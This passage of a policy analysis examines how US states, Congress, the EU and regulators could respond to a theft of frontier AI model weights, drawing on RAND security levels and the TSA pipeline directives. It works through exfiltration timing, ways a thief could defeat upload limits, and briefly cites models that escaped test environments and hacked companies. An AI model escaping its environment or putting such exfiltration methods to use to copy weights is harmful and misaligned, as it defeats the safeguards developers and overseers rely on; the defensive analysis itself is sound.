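| Supply chain exclusion | Finding of a sabotage risk by the defence secretary or another agency head | Days to weeks | No, it only ends purchases | Until lifted | Retaliation, or no real risk of sabotage |
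| SI Force deadlines | Agreement between companies and officials | Days | No, they are promises | As long as both sides keep to them | No statute to enforce |
| TSA pipeline directives | Finding by the TSA's head that transport security needs immediate action | Days | Not for AI developers | 90 days unless the oversight board ratifies | Must protect transport |

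## What Congress, the states and the European Union require or could require

Legislators who want to act quickly after a crisis usually start from existing text. If someone stole a leading model's weights in 2027, legislators could draw on laws in three American states and the European Union that deal with protecting weights, and on several bills that members of Congress have drafted. The state laws let each developer decide how strong its protection should be. EU law requires "adequate" protection but doesn't define the word.

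### State laws built on the developer's own plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

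The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer can comply with a framework that says it defends against criminals but not against foreign intelligence services, as Anthropic's in effect does. But the developer must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to describe their controls vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break.

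Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Neither deadline applies to a theft that has not yet killed or injured anyone. An employee could still reveal such a theft. The law protects staff who handle safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and a concealed theft of a powerful model might qualify.

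New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

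Illinois's audits could make the published plans more reliable. But an auditor who checks a company against its own plan can find only violations of that plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass.

### Stronger wording that two governors turned down

State legislatures have twice passed tougher requirements. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to protect large models with "reasonable" technical and physical measures suited to the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient attackers who often work for national governments. Developers would also have had to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if no one had been harmed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

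New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's new law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

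Neither governor's main complaint was about guarding weights, so a theft would give legislators a good reason to bring the old wording back. California could achieve much of this by deleting the few words in SB 53 that require death or injury before a theft counts as a critical safety incident.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's suppliers

Congress has passed one law that directly addresses the security of weights. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. These must cover risks from insiders and suppliers, as well as tampering and theft, and should be strictest for the most capable systems. The department is to build on its existing rules for contractors and add the new requirements to its purchasing regulations.

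The section binds only the Pentagon, and Congress let the department decide how quickly suppliers must report a theft. The section sets no separate penalty, but a supplier that broke the terms of its contract could lose it, and one that lied about complying could face a fraud suit. The terms would not cover any developer that the Pentagon refuses to buy from, which in 2026 included Anthropic.

Still, section 1513 may produce the first official American standard for protecting weights. If the department finishes the standard before a theft, Congress could extend it to every frontier developer and avoid months of technical drafting.

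### Europe's duty of adequate protection

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's introductory notes mention model theft as a danger and securing the weights as a remedy.

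That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also tell a provider to comply, and in serious cases it can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

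In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in some of the act's detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers that the model's abilities make likely. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company choose the level.

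The code also suggests particular measures:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- background checks on people who could reach them
- security reviews by outside experts

A company can substitute other measures that work equally well. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

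The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but it defines those incidents by the harm they cause, much as California does. The code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and expressly includes the copying of weights. It is the only AI law or code in force that clearly requires a developer to tell an AI regulator about a theft that has caused no harm.

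That report would go to EU authorities, who have no duty to pass it on to the US government. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a model used only internally. Thieves may want such a model most, since developers' internal models tend to be stronger than the ones they sell.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's framework duties, including cybersecurity for weights, "closely track the state laws". The draft's penalties of $1 million to $3 million also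 matched those in the state laws, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

In July, the two members introduced a revised text in the U.S. House of Representatives under a new name, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, as well as changing or copying them without permission. The developer would have to report the incident to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days and that three of the four kinds of incident in the July bill require no harm.

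The definition is so broad that it might count an engineer opening the wrong folder as unauthorised access, and a regulator that receives hundreds of such reports could miss the important one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that, four years after Congress passed its cyber incident reporting law for critical infrastructure, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report under it. A rule that listed minor mistakes separately would help.

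The July bill is ambiguous about whether the government could set a minimum level of protection for model weights. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that includes "information relating to" how they secure nonpublic weights. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and could try to use them to require a level of protection such as SL4. Developers would reply that Congress had let the under secretary decide only what a framework must discuss, and had left the strength of the protection to them. The developers' reading fits the bill's wording slightly better. Congress could add a sentence to the bill if it wanted to make a minimum level of protection mandatory.

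The bill requires the department to follow the usual notice-and-comment process. That process has an exception for good cause, so after a theft the under secretary could try to tighten the requirements immediately and take comments later. He could also order an extra outside assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that violated its reporting or framework duties would risk a penalty of $1 million for each day it did so.

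#### An emergency power aimed at models

The bill's emergency section would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill broadly defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An order would bind the developer as soon as it was delivered. The first order would be provisional and could last up to 45 days, while a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if deliberate, up to ten years in prison.

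This power would be poorly suited to a theft. The secretary would have to find that the developer's own work with the model was dangerous, but after a theft the danger comes from the thief's copy. The definition of catastrophic risk does cover a developer's "storage" of a model, but the emergency section does not include storage among the activities the secretary can restrict.

Another clause offers a way around this, because an order can depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are present. If a spy still had access to the network where a developer was training its next model, the secretary could forbid further training until the company had removed the intruder and isolated the servers. The secretary would have to show that the new model threatened mass harm. Such an order would be close to a security directive, though it would bind only the company it named.

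The bill would also narrow federal powers by making its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government would need a different justification to issue another letter like the June export letter. An order that only required a company to store its weights more securely might not be covered by this restriction, because it would not limit development or use.

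The July text would have barred states from imposing their own reporting duties for AI incidents, including weight theft. The ban would have applied immediately, but the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up its reporting system, so developers might have had no AI incident law to report under in the meantime. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about the bill's private auditors, who would take years to organise.

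### The December bills and Anthropic's draft

By December 2026, Trahan had revised the bill again and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it.

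Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing can be a strong way to enforce security if the regulator may refuse a licence to a company that guards its weights badly. But a developer that kept a model for its own use would not need this approval, even though its weights could still be stolen.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. This suits weight security better than testing only before release, because a model is worth stealing from the day its training ends. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other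 companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues likewise discuss the bills as ways to control what models do, and their comparison does not mention theft. The commerce secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to start.

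Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised most of it but found "good provisions on AI company security protocols", an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. His main objections concerned enforcement. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would not have to defer to the department's judgement, and it would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

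The draft would also never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on frontier AI. So even if its security provisions were good when it passed, improving them after a theft would probably take another act of Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). After the June order, the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved.

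The table compares the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the bill with the most specific wording on weights, with the laws in force or about to take effect.

| Text | Protection of weights | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own published plan | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own published plan | No | January 2027 |
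| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own plan, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | January 2027 |
| Section 1513 | Contract terms for the Pentagon's AI suppliers | Depends on the terms | When the terms enter contracts |
| EU AI Act and code | "Adequate" protection, with a security goal that the developer sets | Yes for signatories, within 5 days | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer's own plan, with federal minimum requirements | Yes, within 72 hours | Minimum requirements within 180 days, plans within a year |

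### What could move first

The European Commission could act under existing law. It could ask a developer for documents the day after a theft became public and argue that the protection had been inadequate. The theft alone wouldn't prove that, since a top intelligence service can defeat good defences, and the Commission would have to define adequate protection against such an attacker. It might also hesitate to penalise an American company that had just become a victim, especially if the US government objected. But because it can already act and its fines are large enough to matter, the Commission could be the first to make a binding demand for better weight security.

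Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new session begins in January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text within days, but committee work must start again. Little of that work had progressed far. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

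Democrats will control the new Congress, so the sponsors of all three main bills will belong to the majority and can expect hearings. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The new bills leave state laws in place, which may make Republican support harder to win, because many Republicans and developers wanted one national rulebook in return for accepting federal regulation. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws, and a Senate draft from September combined the same override with the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

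A weight theft could give members of Congress a different reason to vote yes, because guarding American technology from China appeals to both parties. It would probably help a narrow bill more than a broad one. Congress could take the FRONTIER Act's definition of a reportable theft, add the 72-hour deadline and attach both to the annual defence authorisation act, which carried section 1513 and which Congress almost always passes by December. Members have other small measures ready. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would improve the tracking of AI security incidents. A bipartisan bill from July would let developers share information about distillation and other threats, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). A House bill would have the GAO audit how well developers protect weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

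The broad bills would take effect slowly even if Congress passed them quickly. If the July FRONTIER text had become law on 1 March 2027, its minimum requirements would have been due in late August and the developers' plans a year after signing. Most of the SAFE AI Act, if signed on the same day, would start in September 2028. Its power to halt models would start earlier, but that provision does the least about theft.

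In July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had been developing since at least June. By then, the press was also covering a separate "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors cited both the intrusion and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. After a theft of model weights, members of Congress could be just as quick to introduce bills written for another problem.

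### Whether existing duties help or hinder a mandate

Existing laws could make a new mandate less likely because people could cite them as evidence that the government was already acting. A developer could point to its published framework, its auditor and its report to New York. California's attorney general could sue the developer, which would look like firm action even if the penalty were $1 million. Members of Congress who dislike regulation could argue for waiting to see how the new laws work, and that would be hard to dismiss while Illinois's first audits were still a year away. The health rule that stalled after the Change Healthcare attack is a cautionary example, because an older rule was already in place.

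Existing laws could instead make emergency rules easier to pass, because lawmakers find it easier to amend a law than to create one. The state laws already define a frontier developer, so Congress would not need a long argument about who is covered. Companies have written plans that describe their security, so officials can compare them and turn the best practices into requirements. The TSA's first pipeline directive and New York's rule for credit bureaus both came quickly partly because they built on existing text. Developers that do business in Europe also already have a written security goal, so they would have difficulty arguing that a similar American duty is impossible to meet.

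The second argument is stronger for reporting than for protection. A small amendment would close an obvious gap in reporting and place little burden on developers. But the state laws set no minimum level of protection that a legislature could raise, so a real standard would be a new kind of obligation, and developers would fight it as such.

Much would also depend on whether the victim had followed its own plan. If it had skipped controls it had promised, politicians could blame one careless company and leave punishment to existing laws. If it had kept its promises and still lost the weights, the theft would show that a developer can obey every American AI law and remain vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. The second case would be a better argument for a binding standard, and Anthropic's published plans already partly support that argument.

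## Whether rules written in haste would stop a capable thief

The TSA wrote its second pipeline directive within about ten weeks of the attack on Colonial Pipeline and replaced most of the text a year later. An emergency order for AI developers could make the same mistake and demand measures that don't suit the systems they are meant to protect. It might also have to stop a far more capable attacker than DarkSide, the criminal gang behind the Colonial attack.

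### The pipeline directive and its rewrite

The July 2021 directive required operators to adopt specific protective measures by set deadlines. Many of the measures came from office computing, but a pipeline also depends on industrial controllers that run pumps and valves. One rule required operators to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems fairly quickly, which is much harder than resetting passwords in an office, according to SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility*. Ron Fabela of the industrial security company SynSaber called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords" in The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines* (2022).

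Some operators could not tell which of their computers the directive covered. In August 2021 several trade associations complained to the TSA that companies were guessing whether it applied to their finance and personnel networks. They added in their letter, published by GPA Midstream (2021), that some companies ran cybersecurity centrally for businesses in several countries, including some unrelated to pipelines. The associations asked the TSA not to penalise operators that were still waiting for answers.

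The directive let pipeline operators propose alternative measures, but many waited a long time for an answer. By July 2022 they had sent in 380 requests, of which the TSA had processed 41, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). The agency had only 39 employees working on pipelines in July 2021, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and it later had to form a team of technical experts, policy writers and lawyers to work through the backlog.

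Operators also warned that the measures could interrupt the fuel supply, but there is little evidence for that. A government fact sheet that Nextgov obtained counted fewer than ten such warnings, and the federal pipeline safety regulator found no risk of disruption in any of them. The directive was a poor fit and slow to administer but does not seem to have been dangerous.

The TSA repaired the rules in steps. In December 2021 it changed the deadlines for installing security updates, and in May 2022 it gave operators 24 hours instead of 12 to report an incident. It issued the full rewrite on 21 July 2022. DHS lists four results that operators now had to achieve:

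- Divide their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if hackers get into the office computers.
- Keep unauthorised people out of critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously for threats and faults.
- Install security updates promptly, according to risk.

The rewritten pipeline rules set the goal, but each operator chose its own methods for meeting it and described them in a plan that the TSA had to approve. The state AI laws also rely on a company's own plan, but they don't specify how secure the weights must be or require a regulator to approve the plan.

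Operators had 90 days to submit their plans. The TSA set itself no deadline for responding, and the old requirements applied until it approved the plans, as Fabela told SecurityWeek.

Later audits found that the TSA had not followed up properly. In September 2023 the DHS inspector general reported that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the second directive, according to HSToday. The TSA had no formal system for tracking compliance and could not easily tell which requirements remained unmet. The inspector general recommended finishing a permanent rule. The TSA planned to publish it by September 2024 but had issued only a proposal by that November. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports that GAO also found that the directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, the kind of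 attack that had prompted them.

A regulator overseeing half a dozen AI developers would receive far fewer requests than the pipeline industry sent in, and a small team could read every plan closely. But the team would have to understand how developers train and serve models. The TSA had dealt with pipeline security for years and still wrote rules for industrial equipment that were suited to office computers.

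### What developers could do in weeks, months and years

RAND (2024) groups its protective measures by the type of attacker they are meant to stop. The table below sorts some of them by how long they would probably take to adopt. These timings are judgements. A measure counts as quick if a developer could adopt it with existing staff and equipment, and slow if it depends on new chips or buildings.

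| Time needed | Measure | RAND level at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Delete spare copies of the weights and keep the rest on a few monitored systems | SL2 |
| Weeks | Cut the number of people and machines that can reach the weights | SL3 |
| Weeks | Require a second person to approve sensitive actions | SL3 |
| Weeks | Limit outgoing data with existing network equipment | A weaker version of an SL4 measure |
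| Months | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | SL3 |
| Months | Pay an elite outside team to attack the system, with access to its design and code | SL3 |
| Months or longer | Enforce the limit on outgoing data in hardware | SL4 |
| Years | Use chips that protect the weights even if the surrounding computer is compromised | SL4, with stricter requirements at SL5 |
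| Years | Keep the weights on an isolated network in a specially built facility | SL5 |

In 2026, Anthropic adopted some of the quick measures, such as cutting access to its weights, without being ordered to. An order could make every frontier developer do the same, and inspectors could check much of it within days.

Even a quick measure can be a mistake if it comes before the tools it depends on. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought a developer could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposed better software that would let researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. An order that capped access in the first month, before that software existed, could stop much of a company's research.

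The slow measures depend on other companies. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a developer may have to change how its data centres work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the chips on sale still fell short of what SL5 requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical tampering. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade the chip maker to add it during design, years before delivery.

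Making buildings secure also takes years. The draft standard borrows from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret information. It calls for double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, shielding against stray radio signals, and protected cabling. Even if a government ordered all of this the day after a theft, no company could finish it that year.

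### How far away SL4 and SL5 are

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its researchers did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They described SL4 as demanding but did not call it impossible. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. It also relies on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. RAND judged that technology feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

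Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A rule that simply ordered companies to "reach SL4" would turn that disagreement into a legal dispute over what counts as compliance.

Newer estimates suggest slow progress. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in May 2025, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Different people made these estimates, so comparing them can't show exactly how much security changed, but neither suggests that any developer has fully reached SL4. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published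 by the think tank IFP, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Nevo warns that if national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, the country would "still be years away" from managing it.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation. They say a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only if it had started on the buildings and hardware years earlier. The group exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to stress urgency, but the need to start early is hard to dispute because developers can't buy the chips until someone has designed them.

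If a foreign intelligence service stole a model in early 2027, an order to reach SL5 would therefore have no effect on the developer's weakest points for at least a year or two. Some quicker measures could still make the next theft much harder, and the most promising is the limit on outgoing data.

### Moving a two-terabyte file

The time to copy a file over a network is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, sending them takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The last column of the table assumes the thief has compressed the file to a quarter of its size.

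| Limit on outgoing data | 2-terabyte file | Compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A thief could finish the theft in about an hour at the fastest speed, but would have to stay hidden for six months at the slowest. By then the developer would probably have a better model, since Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months.

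The limit suits weights because the file is so large and a thief needs nearly all of it. A model missing half its weights barely works, if at all, while half a customer database is still worth stealing. A limit of one megabit per second would not protect a list of passwords, which a thief could copy in seconds.

It also works regardless of how the thief got in, because the thief still has to move the file. A rule that makes staff change their passwords stops an intruder who depends on a stolen password, and it might have kept DarkSide out of Colonial. A leading intelligence service has other ways in. RAND warns that such a service may hold dozens of zero-day exploits at a time, and cites research that found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and anyone else detecting it. RAND also describes phishing attacks that defeat common forms of multi-factor authentication,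 though physical security keys resist them better. A developer should still have good login security, but should not rely on it alone to stop a state.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the general case for such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He pointed out that a model's answers are small compared with its weights, so a developer might be able to cap outgoing data at a level that is enough to serve customers but too low for a thief to take the model. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over the entire connection would need almost six days to send two terabytes. If the thief could use only 1% of the capacity because the file had to be hidden among real answers, the theft would take about 19 months.

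A thief can weaken this protection by storing each of the weights less precisely, which shrinks the file. The model becomes somewhat worse but often remains useful. He can also copy from several sites at once. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each allows one megabit per second, he can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 18.5 days instead of 185. A regulator would therefore have to limit the total transfer rate across all sites, or reduce the number of sites.

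An intruder who controls the network equipment may be able to remove a limit that exists only in its settings, so RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, and the draft SL5 standard calls for a physical limit around the machines that hold the weights. The settings-only version, which a company could install within weeks, would slow down a criminal gang more reliably than an intelligence service.

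Insiders may not need the network. A two-terabyte drive is cheap and fits in a pocket, so the limit has to come with a ban on personal devices near the machines, inspections at the door and a second person present. An engineer who is allowed to move weights between data centres could also send a copy elsewhere, disguised as a normal transfer. The draft standard would make companies carry large transfers on encrypted drives, but according to the draft itself, that could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

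A patient spy might still accept the slow route. Salt Typhoon stayed inside American telephone networks for years, so a wait of 185 days would not necessarily deter a state that badly wanted a particular model. The developer would have to watch for small, steady flows of data as well as sudden large ones.

Thieves also want things much smaller than a weight file, such as research discoveries that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the protection of these discoveries. RAND, which published the study, notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A thief who learned how to train a comparable model would not need the weights, but would still have to pay for the training.

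RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The supporters have the stronger case when the weights are kept in a few places and the machines holding them mostly send out text, which is much smaller than the weights. The critics have a better case during training, when machines in different buildings may need to exchange huge amounts of data. A sensible emergency order would apply the limits to finished models first and give developers longer to comply during training.

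### The case against haste

Security rules for developers won't stop a foreign state that has already stolen the best American model from using it to attack hospitals or find flaws in government software. The most urgent work then may be to fix the weaknesses the model could find and warn potential targets. An administration that spent the first month after a theft negotiating over access lists might neglect this work.

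Officials also tend to guard against the attack they have just seen. After an al-Qaeda recruit tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, American airport screeners paid much more attention to shoes, and from 2006 nearly every passenger had to take them off. The TSA dropped that rule only in July 2025. If a thief got a model's weights through a careless contractor, an emergency order would probably concentrate on contractors. RAND identified about 38 distinct routes to the weights and warned that extra protection on one does not make up for gaps in another. A capable thief could choose a different route next time.

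Excluding foreign employees, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did, would be the quickest way to look tough on espionage, but it could seriously damage the companies it was supposed to protect. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) estimated that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, but a ban on foreign staff would remove many of the people who build the models, and some might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

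It would not remove the insider threat either, since Chelsea Manning, who leaked classified documents, was an American soldier with a security clearance. There is a real argument for stricter checks on people whose families a foreign government can threaten, but a developer can limit those checks to the few people who can reach the weights, whatever their nationality. The draft SL5 standard does this with five levels of vetting based on a person's access. The draft says it is unclear whether private companies can vet people well enough for the top level without the government's help.

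Large developers could also turn a rushed rule to their advantage. Officials would need their expertise, because few people outside these companies know how to protect weights at this scale. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among other contributors. Such help is reasonable for a technical draft and probably made it more practical. In an emergency, though, these companies might propose measures that they had already adopted and that smaller rivals could not afford. They might also try to extend the rules to developers that publish their weights, for whom a duty of secrecy would amount to a ban.

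Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known argument against laws made in a crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she studied the accounting law enacted in July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Romano reviewed the research and found that most studies had found no link between such consulting and worse audits. She concluded that Congress had adopted ideas that advocates had been promoting for years, without seriously asking whether they would have prevented the scandals.

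Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) extended the argument to financial regulation in general. It argues that legislators act before they know what went wrong and take whatever proposals are available, even those written for another purpose. The resulting law is then very hard to repeal because the American system requires so many people to agree. Romano recommended that crisis laws expire automatically unless Congress reviews and renews them, and that regulators have the power to grant exemptions.

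A weight theft would fit much of this description. Investigators might need months to work out how the thief got in, while Congress would want to vote within weeks. The bills at hand in late 2026 were mostly about what models do, so legislators might pass one that hardly affected theft. But the RAND measures are a better starting point than the proposals Romano criticised, because researchers designed them to prevent weight theft. Her warning applies more strongly to a broad new statute than to a short order based on those measures.

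### What a quick order could still achieve

An emergency order could prevent a second theft even if it did nothing about the first. A developer that has lost one model is usually training a more capable one, and the thief may still have access to its systems. Preventing a second theft matters more as models improve, so a government that expected rapid progress would have more reason to act after an early theft than after a late one.

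Agencies can also correct a directive much faster than Congress can correct a law. The TSA fixed the worst parts of its pipeline rules within a year. In July 2023 it renewed the second directive with changes meant to make it more effective, according to DHS (2024). By January 2026, operators had to review the design of their networks at least every two years (TSA, 2026), instead of every year as the 2021 version required. Officials tightened some rules and loosened others as they learned more or as companies objected.

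However, an expiry date does not guarantee a serious review. In August 2022 the oversight board let the TSA extend the rewritten directive after its first year without a new vote, if the agency changed only the date, found that the threat still justified the rules and told the board. That made it easier to renew the directive unchanged than to improve it. An order on weights could avoid this by requiring an independent assessment before each renewal and letting any measure lapse if officials could not show what it had achieved.

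The law professor John Coffee raised a broader objection to Romano in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that financial companies lobby all the time, while ordinary investors pay attention only after a crisis. A crisis may therefore be the only chance to pass a strong law, and an automatic expiry date gives the industry a chance to block its renewal once the public has lost interest. The same could happen with AI, because frontier developers will still employ lobbyists two years after a theft, when most voters will have forgotten it.

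Waiting for a better rule is also risky. A delay as long as the one over the permanent pipeline rule would span many generations of AI models. To reduce the risk of a bad rule, officials could immediately order developers to delete spare copies of the weights, reduce access to them and limit outgoing data, because these steps help against many kinds of thief. They could leave decisions about chips, buildings and staff vetting until investigators had reported.

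The pipeline rewrite suggests how to word such an order. It could require a developer to show that nobody could send a complete copy of the weights out of its data centres in less than, say, 60 days, even with compression. The developer would choose how to meet that requirement, so the order would not prescribe a particular device or speed. Inspectors could test the claim by trying to steal a dummy file of the same size. RAND already includes attempts like this among its SL4 measures, so a regulator would not have to invent the test.

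### Writing the rules before the theft

Writing the rules beforehand would avoid much of the trouble with haste. The US government already does this for other emergencies. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept draft presidential orders ready to sign in case of a nuclear attack or similar disaster. In January 2018 the Energy Department set out how it would consult companies and issue orders in a grid security emergency, although no such emergency had occurred.

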